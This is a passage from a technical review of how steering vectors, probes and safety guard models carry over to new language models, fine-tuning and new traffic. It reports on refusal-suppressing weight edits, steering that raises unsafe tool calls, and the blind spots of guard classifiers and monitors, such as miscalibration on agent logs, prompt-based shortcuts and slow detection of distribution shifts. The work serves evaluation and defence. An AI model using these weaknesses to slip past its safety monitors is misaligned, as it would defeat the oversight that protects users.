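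Da Silva and colleagues found that task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven models they tested that had at least 13 billion parameters. Instruction tuning and similar later training improved average results with function vectors but worsened them with task vectors. They also compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes and other design features, but none of these explained which models could be steered. A developer therefore has to try the method on a new model to find out whether it works.

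### A rebuilt vector that worked on one model in three

Ordinary difference-of-means vectors show similar variation. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* reports an attempt to make models more open about what influences their answers. The researchers added a cue to each question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, that pointed to a wrong option. They then built separate vectors for Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B by contrasting reasoning that mentioned the cue with reasoning that didn't.

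Steering reliably improved only Gemma-3 12B. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, it raised the share of that model's answers that mentioned the professor cue by 26 percentage points, while the effect in the other two models was near zero. Four ways of building the vector gave similar gains in Gemma-3 12B, from 24 to 28 points. A poor choice of layer may have contributed to the failures, because the researchers chose each layer by probe accuracy, which they acknowledge is a weak criterion.

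Counting only the cases where steering worked can also make a nearly useless vector look effective. On the science questions in GPQA, steering made Gemma-3 4B start mentioning the professor cue in 13% of all test cases but stop mentioning it in another 11%, a net gain of 2 percentage points.

### A brevity edit after fine-tuning

Once a vector works on a model, its owner may want it to survive further training. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested this with steering built into the model's weights, so that no one has to add a vector each time the model runs. They found a direction d, scaled to length 1, by comparing prompts that asked for very brief answers with prompts that called for long ones. They then changed each weight matrix W that writes into the model's main stream of activations to

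W′ = W + a d dᵀW.

The term dᵀW is what the matrix writes along d. The edit multiplies this component by 1 + a, so it can only amplify a signal the model already produces. With a = 0.5, for example, the matrix writes 1.5 times as much along the brevity direction, and its output in every perpendicular direction is unchanged.

The researchers edited five chat models and asked them 300 questions that invited long explanations, each with an instruction to be very brief. The average response shrank from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. They then fine-tuned copies of each edited model in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The other copies learned by reinforcement learning with a reward model. Preservation is the share of the original shortening that remained:

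preservation = (L_original − L_fine-tuned) / (L_original − L_edited),

where L is the average response length.

| Model | Original | Edited | After supervised fine-tuning | Preserved | After reinforcement learning | Preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 100% | 54.6 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 118% | 77.4 | 109% |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 122% | 75.1 | 102% |
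| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 29% | 15.3 | 113% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −3% | 74.5 | 96% |

Supervised fine-tuning preserved 73% of the effect on average, but no model was close to that average. The three Llama models kept all of it, SOLAR kept none, and Qwen kept 29%. Qwen's result is less serious than it sounds because its answers were short to begin with and grew by only about 10 tokens.

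Values above 100% mean that responses became shorter still during fine-tuning. The training itself may have caused some of this. Glass and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning on the original models, whose answers then averaged 95.9 tokens, compared with 59.4 for the edited models. Most of the brevity after reinforcement learning therefore came from the edit. They don't report this length comparison for supervised fine-tuning. The two kinds of training also used different data, so the table can't show that reinforcement learning generally preserves the effect of steering better.

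How much of an edit survives further training seems to depend on the content of the training data. Glass and colleagues also tested an edit that suppressed refusals, and supervised fine-tuning undid 69% of its effect on average. About 0.1% of the training examples contained refusals, whereas few examples directly opposed brevity. They didn't vary the share of such examples, so we don't know how much opposing data it takes to undo an edit.

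### The edit stayed in the weights

A developer might try to save effort by checking whether the edit is still in the weights. Glass and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning had restored the original strength of the matrices along d:

ρ = (‖dᵀW_fine-tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖).

A ρ of 0 means the strength along d is still that of the edited model, and a ρ of 1 means it is back at its original level. For the brevity edit, supervised fine-tuning gave an average ρ of 0.0004 and a maximum of 0.001. So even in SOLAR, where the behaviour had reverted completely, at most 0.1% of the original strength had returned. Across all 20 runs with both edits, ρ had no significant correlation with how much of the behaviour reverted.

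Fine-tuning changed what the matrices write along the direction d about three times as much as what they write along random directions. But almost all of this change was perpendicular to the pattern that would have cancelled the edit, so the old behaviour must have come back through changes elsewhere in the network.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a matrix in a model produces a brevity signal of 2, and later layers shorten a 160-token answer by 20 tokens for each unit of the signal, leaving 120 tokens. An edit to the matrix doubles the signal to 4, which cuts the answer to 80 tokens. Fine-tuning then changes only the later layers, so that each unit removes 10 tokens. The answer is back at 120 tokens, although the edited matrix still produces a signal of 4. Inspecting the matrix would show that the edit is intact, and only measuring the answers would reveal that they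 are no longer shorter than before the edit.

Glass and colleagues didn't trace which changes restored the behaviour in their models. They suspect the old direction no longer controls it, in which case steering along that direction again wouldn't help. They recommend repeating the behavioural test after every round of training. Developers who can add a vector while the model runs can also build a new one after fine-tuning instead of relying on an old edit.

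Keeping the vector in place during training doesn't guarantee that it stays useful either. Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, added vectors to a model's activations while fine-tuning it on maths problems. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 59.1% to 64.1% when they left the vectors out at test time, but adding a vector again at test time lowered the trained model's accuracy. On Llama-3.2-3B, using the layer that had worked for the Qwen models gave slightly worse results on these problems than ordinary fine-tuning. Several other layers did better.

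### Vectors swapped within a model family

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, moved steering vectors between related models without converting them. They had trained the vectors by reinforcement learning rather than computing them by subtracting averages. The training rewarded correct answers to maths problems and adjusted only the vectors, one per layer. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six maths benchmarks from 14.3 to 42.9, close to the 43.8 reached by training all the weights.

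They then added one model's vectors to another model of the same size and family. In the table, 1 is the improvement a model gets from its own vectors, 0 is no improvement, and a negative value means the vectors made the model worse.

| Vectors moved | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From base to Instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| From Instruct to base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
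| From base to Math | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| From Math to base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| From Instruct to Math | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| From Math to Instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

Thirteen of the 14 swaps helped at least a little, but the median gain was only about a third of the native improvement. Vectors transferred better from a base model to its Instruct version (0.55 to 0.94) than in the opposite direction (0.28 to 0.38). The first direction matters most to a developer who wants to keep an old vector after an update. But a good result in one swap is weak evidence that another will work. For example, the vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the base model three quarters of the possible improvement but made the Instruct model worse.

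Sinii and colleagues also found that a vector trained only for the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B mainly made the model begin its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, gave about 75% of the same improvement. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the favoured word was "Step" and the effect was weaker. Before moving a vector to another model, it is therefore worth checking whether a small change to the prompt gives most of the same improvement, since text doesn't depend on how a model lays out its activations.

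### A map fitted on the vocabulary

Moving a steering vector v between models of different sizes requires a map from one model's activations to the other's. Researchers can fit this map by running both models on the same sentences, as with the Procrustes rotations used for probes. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted one without running either model on any text. Every language model has an output vector u for each token in its vocabulary, and the token's score is the dot product of u and the final activations. Two models with the same tokenizer have output vectors for the same tokens, so the researchers used 100,000 of these tokens to fit a linear map A from one model's output vectors to the other's. The mapped steering vector is Av.

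Adding a steering vector v to a model's final activations changes a token's score by u · v, where u is the token's unembedding vector. In the second model, the steering vector mapped by A changes the score by approximately (Au) · (Av). If A preserves angles and scales all vectors equally, the two changes are proportional, so the vector promotes the same tokens in both models. Researchers normally add steering vectors at a middle layer, but each layer adds its output to the activations it receives, so part of the vector can remain in the final activations.

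Lee and colleagues used these maps to steer Llama-3 8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B versions. They used two-choice questions to measure seven behaviours, including sycophancy and a preference for immediate rewards. The mapped vectors usually changed the answers in much the same way as the 8B model's own vectors. Vectors against toxic language also worked in most transfers between four sizes of GPT-2, but the steering strength still depended on the model, with a factor of 20 for the three smaller versions and 4 for the largest.

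The output vectors of the Gemma 2 models were much less alike across sizes, so this method might work less well for them. Lee and colleagues didn't test steering on Gemma 2.

### Maps fitted on activations

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, transferred steering vectors between the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. They ran both models on the same text (ten million tokens for the base models) and fitted a map, Ah + p, from the smaller model's activations h to the larger model's. Transfer therefore does not require similar output vectors if the map is fitted to the models' activations.

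A mapped vector that made the smaller model mention dogs also made the larger one mention them. On questions about refusal, the mapped vector changed the larger model's answers about as much as its own native vector did, although each plotted point averaged only 15 responses. Bello and colleagues also compared mapped and native vectors on two-choice questions about behaviour. For most tasks, the larger model's preferences under the two vectors were highly correlated, with a low squared error.

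The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. At zero strength, both vectors leave the model unchanged, so the correlation across questions is exactly 1. It would also be 1 if the native vector shifted every answer by the same amount and the mapped vector had no effect. The squared error is more useful because it would detect that difference.

The offset p raises another problem. A steering vector is the difference between two averages, and the offset cancels when both go through the map:

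(Ah₁ + p) − (Ah₂ + p) = A(h₁ − h₂).

Bello and colleagues nevertheless add p to the mapped vector, which pushes the larger model in the same extra direction whatever behaviour the vector is for. They still got good results, but they mention a concurrent study in which maps of this form gave mixed or negative results.

### Unsafe tool calls in models of up to 70 billion parameters

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested mapped vectors on models that can use software tools. Such a model may refuse a harmful request in words and still propose a tool call that carries it out. They counted a response as unsafe if it contained such a call, regardless of the surrounding text, and recorded the calls without executing them.

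They estimated the direction from the smaller of two related models. Each request had four sampled responses, and z is the share of them that were unsafe. The direction is proportional to the average of

(z − average z) × h(x)

over the requests, calculated separately for each of five languages and then added up. If the average share is 25%, a request with two unsafe responses out of four gets a weight of +0.25 and one with none gets −0.25. When every request produces only safe or only unsafe responses, this reduces to the usual difference of means, multiplied by a constant. Bonás and colleagues then fitted a map to the larger model on harmless inputs. They left out the offset.

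Subtracting the mapped direction cut the rate of unsafe calls by 7.65 percentage points in Ministral-3-14B and by 35.15 points in Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers didn't subtract it in Qwen3.5-27B, because that model had proposed no relevant calls in the data used to choose the steering strength. Accuracy on ordinary tool-use tasks changed by between −2.84 and +1.20 points across all the interventions in the study, so the vectors didn't work simply by breaking the models' ability to use tools.

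A second test of whether the direction controls the behaviour is to add it instead of subtracting it, which should make unsafe calls more common. The table compares mapped and native vectors.

| Larger model | Increase with mapped vector (points) | Increase with native vector (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.01 | 0.88 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 3.62 | 7.38 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 27.50 | 76.82 |

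The mapped vector worked far better than the native one in Qwen and worse in the other two models. Part of the difference comes from steering strength, which the researchers chose separately for each vector. In Llama-3.1-70B, the strength was 4 for the mapped vector and 8 for the native one. Retention for Qwen would be more than 8,000%, mostly because the native vector had so little effect.

Bonás and colleagues also tried control vectors at the same layer and strength. Random directions changed the rate in the larger models by at most 1.63 points. But in Llama-3.1-70B, a direction built from shuffled labels increased unsafe calls by 46.50 points, more than the mapped vector did. Shuffling removes the link between a request and the model's behaviour on it, so this increase can't come from information in the labels. Unlike a random direction, one built from shuffled labels is still a combination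 of real activations. Perhaps steering strongly along many such directions makes this model more likely to call tools. This control concerns only the increase in unsafe calls, so the reduction may or may not have the same weakness.

The measured reduction also depends on which language model judges the responses. For Llama-3.1-70B, it ranged from 12.38 to 38.62 points across three judges, and no person checked the labels. The effect had the same direction with all three, but its size is uncertain.

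### Why writing is harder than reading

Sadeghi and Becker found that steering vectors usually work less well than probes after being mapped to another model. A probe can use any direction along which the two classes differ, but a steering vector needs a direction that the model's later layers use to produce the answer.

Suppose two activations each differ by 2 on average between harmful and harmless requests, with a standard deviation of 1, but only the first affects the model's response. A probe that reads only the second has an AUC of 0.92, but adding any amount to that activation doesn't change the response. If a map from another model to this one places the whole direction on the second activation, a probe will seem to have transferred perfectly, but a steering vector will have no effect.

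Errors in the map also do more damage when steering. Let e be the error in a mapped direction. A probe with weights w + e gives the score

(w + e) · h = w · h + e · h.

If activations hardly vary along e, the last term is almost the same for every input and doesn't affect the ranking. Steering instead produces

h′ = h + λ(v + e),

which adds the error at full strength, usually at every token. It may push the activations into a region that they never normally reach, where the later layers' response is hard to predict.

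Steering vectors are also more sensitive to scale than probes. Doubling all of a probe's weights doesn't change how it ranks examples or its AUC, but doubling a steering vector that works well can make the model's text incoherent. A map between models can therefore get the direction right but produce a vector that is too weak or too strong for the new model.

The study of chain-of-thought faithfulness compared probing with steering directly. On MMLU, probes predicted whether a model would mention the cue with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.98, but steering had almost no effect on that benchmark in the two smaller models. Across the four types of cue on GPQA, the probe's AUC was unrelated to the steering effect in all three models. The probe scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test data to choose the best layer.

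Choosing a steering layer by probe accuracy can be misleading. Bonás and colleagues chose their layers this way and acknowledge that the best layer for prediction may not be the best for intervention. For Llama-3.1-70B, the procedure selected the second-to-last of 80 layers, which left only one later layer to process the change. A developer who wants to steer a new model can use a probe to narrow down the candidate layers, but has to compare layers and steering strengths by the text the model generates.

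## Safety classifiers on text and traffic they were not built for

Unlike a probe or a steering vector, a guard model can be used with any language model, but its accuracy depends on how closely the new text resembles its training data. Guards that work well on chat messages often fail on the logs of AI agents, and their confidence scores are little help in detecting these failures. A formal statistical guarantee holds only for traffic similar to the sample used to derive it. In one test, the certified minimum was 90% correct answers, but the actual share fell to 75% when off-topic questions became more common.

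### How developers train a guard model

Developers collect prompts and responses, label each one as safe or unsafe, and fine-tune a language model to produce the label. The guard's input contains an instruction, a list of forbidden kinds of content and the conversation. Its output is "safe" or "unsafe", usually followed in the second case by a category such as self-harm. The confidence comes from the scores z that the guard gives to the two possible words:

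P(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / [exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)].

The responses used to train a guard model are written by a language model. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-Guard's developers used internal Llama checkpoints and Aegis-Guard's developers used Mistral. The choice matters because models refuse and comply in different ways. If all the training responses come from a model whose refusals begin with an apology, the guard could learn to treat an opening apology as a sign of safety. It would then miss a response from another model that apologises before giving dangerous instructions.

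Some guards also rely on the prompt when they are supposed to classify the response. Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts and replaced every response with a single space. Llama-Guard gave "safe" an average probability of 62% after the safe prompts and 29% after the unsafe ones. Such a guard is likely to flag harmless refusals of harmful requests, so its error rate will depend on how often the new chatbot refuses.

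### Calibration error

Operators often act on a guard's confidence, for example by applying its decision automatically when confidence is at least 90% and sending other cases to a reviewer. This works only if the guard is calibrated, meaning that decisions with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a guard is from this. The calculation sorts N decisions into bins by confidence and takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin. It then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of decisions n_b:

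ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Here is an invented example with 100 decisions. Confidence starts at 50% because the guard chooses the more likely of two labels.

| Confidence | Decisions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 10 | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.0 |
| 70–90% | 20 | 80% | 70% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 90–100% | 70 | 98% | 80% | 18 | 12.6 |

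The expected calibration error (ECE) is 14.6 points. With a cut-off of 90%, the operator would apply 70 decisions without review, and 14 of them would be wrong.

A safety classifier can have a good F1 score and still be poorly calibrated. On prompts containing jailbreak attacks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 and an expected calibration error of 34.9 points.

### The model that wrote the response

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on responses that ten language models had written to jailbreak prompts. They calculated F1 and ECE separately on each model's responses. The table gives the lowest and highest values for six of the guards.

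| Guard | Source of training responses | F1 | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | Llama checkpoints | 44.4–74.6 | 10.5–49.4 |
| Llama-Guard 3 | Llama checkpoints | 60.0–91.2 | 17.1–36.5 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | Mistral | 31.2–89.3 | 22.2–40.8 |
| WildGuard | Several models | 80.0–94.5 | 9.2–37.3 |
| HarmBench-Llama | Several models | 70.6–100 | 6.4–26.7 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | Several models | 80.0–100 | 3.0–30.1 |

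The three guards trained on several models' responses had average F1 scores of 87 to 90, compared with 62 to 80 for the five Llama-Guard and Aegis-Guard models. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the training responses, but they didn't test this by training guards that differed only in that variety. The two HarmBench guards also had an advantage because their developers had used these same responses for validation. WildGuard, which averaged 87, is the fairer example, but its calibration still varied widely depending on which model wrote the responses.

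A guard can score lower on responses from a familiar model than on responses from others. Eight of the nine guards, including Llama-Guard and Llama-Guard 3, had their lowest F1 on responses from Llama 2. This may be because Llama 2 gave fewer unsafe responses, since F1 falls when unsafe text is rare. For example, a guard that catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones has an F1 of 90 if half of the responses are unsafe, but 64 if a tenth of them are.

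The calibration figures are also noisy because each language model contributed only 33 to 69 responses. If a guard is right 75% of the time, its measured accuracy on ten decisions will be off by 11 points on average. Combining all the responses reduces the noise but can hide real errors. The more permissive version of Aegis-Guard had an ECE of 12.1 points on the combined set, but averaged 27.6 over the ten separate sets. Part of this difference is noise. But if a guard is overconfident on one model's responses and underconfident on another's, the errors also cancel in the combined figure. An operator who uses the guard with only one model would still get the larger error.

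### Formats the guard has not seen

Guards now also have to check the logs of AI agents, which contain tool calls and their results, and conversations that come with a company's own rules. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested six public guards on three benchmarks with inputs like these. ATBench contains long agent logs, while PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench require the guard to judge whether behaviour breaks a policy that comes with the input. Each cell gives F1, then ECE in points.

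| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7.3 / 38.9 | 59.5 / 32.3 | 13.2 / 41.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 9.8 / 49.2 | 4.3 / 41.4 | 56.7 / 39.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 8.3 / 35.0 | 8.0 / 37.6 | 70.4 / 15.4 |
| AgentDoG 4B | 71.1 / 33.6 | 60.6 / 46.3 | 65.9 / 44.7 |
| PolicyGuard 4B | 7.1 / 45.0 | 87.6 / 15.2 | 72.0 / 8.2 |
| DynaGuard | 60.5 / 22.0 | 59.3 / 45.7 | 75.5 / 19.4 |
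| UniGuard 0.6B | 66.4 / 7.9 | 64.8 / 10.0 | 74.9 / 5.9 |

Every public guard had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 30 points on at least one benchmark. The smaller Qwen3Guard had an ECE of only 2 to 9 points on ordinary prompts and responses, so a developer who checked its calibration there would have seen no problem. Specialised guards were just as narrow. PolicyGuard did very well on the policy-violation benchmark but almost completely failed on the agent logs. AgentDoG, which was designed for agent logs, was the best guard on them but still had an ECE of 33.6 points.

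The last row is a guard that Pham and colleagues built from the smaller Qwen3Guard. They took 1,000 public safety cases and had a language model rewrite each one as a conversation, an agent log and a log of several agents working together. They then added two training objectives to the usual labelling task. The first, contrastive learning, makes the guard's internal representations of different versions of the same case more alike. The second compares the guard's confidence on one version with the average probability it gives to the correct label on the other versions, and penalises confidence above that average more heavily than confidence below it.

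Fine-tuning on the rewritten cases alone raised the average F1 from 24 to 56, and the full method raised it to 69. Expected calibration error fell from 43 to 33 points with fine-tuning alone and to 8 with the full method. New training data accounted for most of the gain in F1, but good calibration required the extra objectives. UniGuard's F1 on ordinary prompts and responses changed by at most about one point.

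UniGuard's training data included artificial agent logs, so ATBench tested UniGuard on a new log format rather than an entirely new kind of input. Pham and colleagues don't claim that it works on new kinds of harm, new tools or failures missing from the training data.

Even the position of a text in the guard's template can affect how well the guard performs. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) used WildGuard to check financial texts against professional rules. The AUC was 0.51 when they entered each text as a user's message and 0.87 when they entered the same text as an assistant's response.

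### Holding out whole data sources

Sadhu and colleagues held out whole data sources instead of single examples. They used eleven sources, four on compliance with regulations or professional rules and seven on harmful content. Holding out each source in turn, they trained a mean-shift probe on activations of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from the other ten and tested it on the one held out. They did the same with a classifier based on word counts. The table gives AUCs for four of the sources and the average over all eleven.

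| Held-out source | Probe trained on the other sources | Word counts from the other sources | Probe trained on this source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniCompliance (regulatory cases) | 0.783 | 0.523 | 0.976 |
| TRIDENT law | 0.549 | 0.865 | 0.777 |
| ToxicChat | 0.706 | 0.674 | 0.846 |
| BeaverTails | 0.820 | 0.703 | 0.810 |
| Average of eleven | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.849 |

The probe's retention was about 65%, and on average it did no better than word counts. It did much better than word counts on some sources and much worse on others, with word counts ahead on six of the eleven.

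Leaving out one source still leaves similar ones in the training data. When Sadhu and colleagues trained the probe only on the four compliance sources, its average AUC on the safety sources was 0.55, where chance is 0.5. When they trained it on the safety sources and tested it on the compliance sources, the average was 0.48. On finance and law texts, the probe trained on safety data had an AUC of about 0.3, well below chance.

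Guard models were also tested on the regulatory cases in OmniCompliance. For comparison, the table includes a probe trained on labelled cases from the same areas of regulation. The last column shows F1 after each threshold was reset using ten pairs of labelled cases per area.

| Detector | AUC | F1, original threshold | F1, reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.908 | 15.8 | 76.6 |
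| WildGuard | 0.875 | 12.4 | 69.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.749 | 26.5 | 54.2 |
| HarmBench guard | 0.735 | 9.4 | 59.1 |
| Probe | 0.952 | 89.7 | 87.1 |

The guards' AUCs show that they ranked the cases much better than their F1 scores at the original thresholds suggest. Those F1 scores make the guards look useless for this task, but a few labels recovered much of the loss. A word-count classifier had an AUC of 0.896, higher than three of the four guards, but unlike the guards, it and the probe had learned from cases in the same areas.

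As with probes, a safety classifier's threshold that works on one kind of harmless text can produce many false positives on another. WildGuard flagged 0.3% of ordinary instructions but 75% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous.

A test source can also contain its own shortcuts. Sadhu and colleagues found that word counts could predict most of the labels in four of seven public compliance benchmarks. On DynaBench, which Pham and colleagues used, a word-count classifier had an AUC of 0.98 when trained on part of the test set and tested on the rest, but the same kind of classifier did little better than chance when trained on the benchmark's separate training set. UniGuard was never trained on DynaBench's test set, so this shortcut probably doesn't explain its score.

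### Detectors that ignore the rule

A compliance detector should give a different answer when the rule changes. Sadhu and colleagues tested this with 200 sets, each with two rules and two cases. In one set, the first rule lets a bank make simplified checks on dormant personal accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. The second rule swaps the two limits. The cases are a personal account and an institutional account, each holding $2,500. Simplified checks on the personal account break the first rule and comply with the second, and the reverse holds for the institutional account. A detector therefore can't determine the answer from the rule or the case alone.

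Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard had AUCs of 0.50 and 0.52 on these sets, which is unsurprising because they use a fixed list of harms and don't take a custom rule as input. Latent Policy Guard does take one, but it reached only 0.54. In another test, the rule a case had broken was replaced with the one that permitted it. Latent Policy Guard changed its verdict from unsafe to safe in only 7% of cases, although it usually cited the right rule by its position in the list of rules.

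The task is solvable, since an ordinary eight-billion-parameter language model had an AUC of 0.85 when it could reason step by step, though that test covered only 40 of the 200 sets. The same model had an AUC of 0.51 when it had to answer in one word. A guard's good score under one company's rules is therefore weak evidence that it will follow another company's.

### What a formal guarantee covers

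Operators can also ask for a statistical guarantee. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) study systems that answer only when a confidence score is above a threshold and otherwise pass the case on. They certify a minimum level of precision, which is the share of the system's answers that are correct. Coverage is the share of all cases that the system answers.

To certify a precision of 90%, the operator first fixes the model, the score and the order in which to test possible thresholds. The operator then draws a fresh labelled sample and counts the errors E among the n answered cases. The threshold passes if so few errors would be unlikely with a true error rate of 10%:

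P(at most E errors in n answers, if the error rate is 10%) ≤ 5%.

With no errors, this takes 29 answers, because 0.9²⁹ is 4.7%. With one error, it takes 46. An operator who follows this procedure has at most a 5% chance of certifying a system whose precision is below 90%. The guarantee applies to the average over all answers, so an individual answer may have less than a 90% chance of being right.

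A system whose true error rate is below the limit can still fail to get a certificate if the sample is too small. If the true error rate is 5%, the sample needs 179 answered cases for an 80% chance of passing. An operator who wants separate guarantees for fifty categories needs 450 answered cases in each, or 13,407 in each if the true error rate is 9%, which is close to the limit.

The method certified an average of 97% of the blocks proposed by a toxic-comment classifier, with a precision target of 90%. For tool calls proposed by the language model Qwen2.5-14B, it certified only 17%.

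All of this assumes that the certification sample and later traffic come from the same distribution. Let x be an input, such as a message, and y its correct label. The distribution can change in several ways.

| What changes | What stays the same | Example | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of inputs, P(x) | Labels for given inputs, P(y given x) | Users write longer messages | Reweight by input, using unlabelled text |
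| Class frequencies, P(y) | Inputs within each class, P(x given y) | Off-topic questions become more common | Reweight by class |
| Labels for given inputs, P(y given x) | Mix of inputs, P(x) | The company changes its rules | Collect new labels |

Reweighting gives more importance to old examples that resemble the new traffic, so it works only if the old sample contains some. A certification sample of chat messages contains no agent logs, so reweighting cannot make it represent them.

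### When off-topic questions become more common

Priye and colleagues tested how a question router performs when the mix of questions changes. The router has the same structure as a safety classifier, because it assigns each question to a category or passes it on. In the original data, 6.25% of questions were off-topic. When the researchers raised this share to 30% and kept the old threshold, precision fell to 0.753.

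An invented example gives similar figures. Suppose the router answers 80% of on-topic questions and gets 96% of those right. It also answers half of the off-topic questions, always wrongly. The second column shows the counts for 16,000 questions at the original shares.

| Answered questions | 6.25% off-topic | Weight | 30% off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-topic, right | 11,520 | 0.747 | 8,602 |
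| On-topic, wrong | 480 | 0.747 | 358 |
| Off-topic, wrong | 500 | 4.8 | 2,400 |
| Precision | 92.2% | | 75.7% |

The router handles each kind of question the same way as before. Precision falls only because a larger share of the questions are the kind it gets wrong.

The weights follow from Bayes' rule. Let P describe the original traffic and Q the new traffic. By Bayes' rule,

P(x given y) = P(y given x) P(x) / P(y).

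If only the class frequencies change, then Q(x given y) equals P(x given y). The probability of seeing input x with label y in the new traffic is therefore

Q(x, y) = Q(y) × P(x given y) = [Q(y) / P(y)] × P(y given x) P(x) = w(y) × P(x, y),

where w(y) = Q(y)/P(y). Each old example counts w(y) times. The weight is 0.30/0.0625 = 4.8 for an off-topic question and 0.70/0.9375 = 0.747 for an on-topic one.

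The same weights correct the probability for a single question. Suppose a question had a 10% chance of being off-topic in the original traffic. In the new traffic the chance is

0.1 × 4.8 / (0.1 × 4.8 + 0.9 × 0.747) = 42%.

A confidence score that the router calculated as before would miss this change completely.

The certificate relies on counting independent examples, so an operator can't count one example 4.8 times. Priye and colleagues instead discarded examples at random until the sample had the right proportion of each class. In the invented case, the operator would keep every off-topic question and 0.747/4.8, or about 16%, of the on-topic ones, leaving 3,333 of the 16,000 questions.

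With weights based on the known class shares, this method restored precision to 0.935, but the router answered only 45.5% of questions. Coverage was low because the threshold has to rise to exclude more off-topic questions, and a smaller sample makes it harder to certify a low threshold. With weights estimated by a classifier, coverage was 68.7%, but precision was 0.867, below the 0.90 target.

Even exact weights work only if the new off-topic questions resemble the old ones. A guard's operator could use the weights to correct for twice as many attacks of a familiar kind, but not for a new kind of attack that the guard fails to detect.

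### When the same text gets a different label

When a company tightens its rules, it may receive the same messages as before, but the correct label for some of them changes. A guard that doesn't take the rules as input will still return the old label with the same confidence. Comparing old and new messages won't reveal the problem, and reweighting changes nothing because the weight Q(x)/P(x) is 1 for every message. To detect the problem, the operator needs messages labeled under the new rules.

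Priye and colleagues simulated such a change by turning some of the router's confident correct answers into errors. At a severity of 5%, new labels and a new threshold restored precision to 0.913, with coverage of 51.7%. At 10%, they couldn't certify any threshold. Raising the threshold normally removes errors because errors are more common at low confidence, but here the new errors were among the most confident answers.

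They also tried to detect the change with a monitor that obtained labels for 5% of the traffic. When the change had a severity of 2.5%, the monitor raised the alarm within 2,000 questions only 11.3% of the time. 5% of 2,000 questions is only 100 labels, and a change of this size adds just two or three errors among them, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

Many operators can't get even these labels, because privacy commitments prevent people from reading the traffic. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) looks for a substitute. The researchers first ran three recent guards on 13 public datasets of attacks and harmless text. The guards averaged between 58% and 69% accuracy and missed 46% to 59% of harmful inputs. The researchers then built models to predict whether a guard's decision is right, and tested each model on a dataset they had left out when building it.

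GPT-5.4 did best when its prompt included ten solved examples. The guard Granite Guardian was right 58% of the time, and GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether each decision was right in 84% of cases. Because there are only two labels, calling a decision wrong amounts to choosing the other label, so GPT-5.4 would have been the more accurate guard.

Smaller models that output a probability ranked the guards' decisions fairly well, with AUCs of up to 0.78. Their probabilities were badly calibrated, with an ECE of at least 20.6 points, so an operator can't average them to estimate a guard's accuracy. The ranking can still help an operator choose which decisions to review. Faulkner and colleagues could keep the highest-scoring 24% to 36% of each guard's decisions with an error rate of at most 10%. But they used the test labels to find the cut-off, which an operator who can't label the traffic would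 have to guess.

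## Tests to run before reuse

Which test reveals a problem most cheaply depends on what changed and on how people use the artifact's output.

| Tested by | What changed | Original test | Transfer test | Cheapest revealing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinney and colleagues | A second agent trained on the simulated runner's reward | First agent did better with more training | Second agent did worse | Train a few new agents on the frozen reward |
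| Malik and colleagues | A reward model trained a policy instead of ranking fixed answers | 72.9 on RewardBench 2 | Policy gained only 0.4 points | Trial training run, scored on separate tasks |
| Tsatsos | Probes read the base models' successors | AUC 0.88–0.93 | AUC 0.87–0.94 | Run labelled prompts through the successor |
| Shire and Kim | A chat version replaced the Mistral base model | 1% false alarms | 15% false alarms | Run stored harmless prompts |
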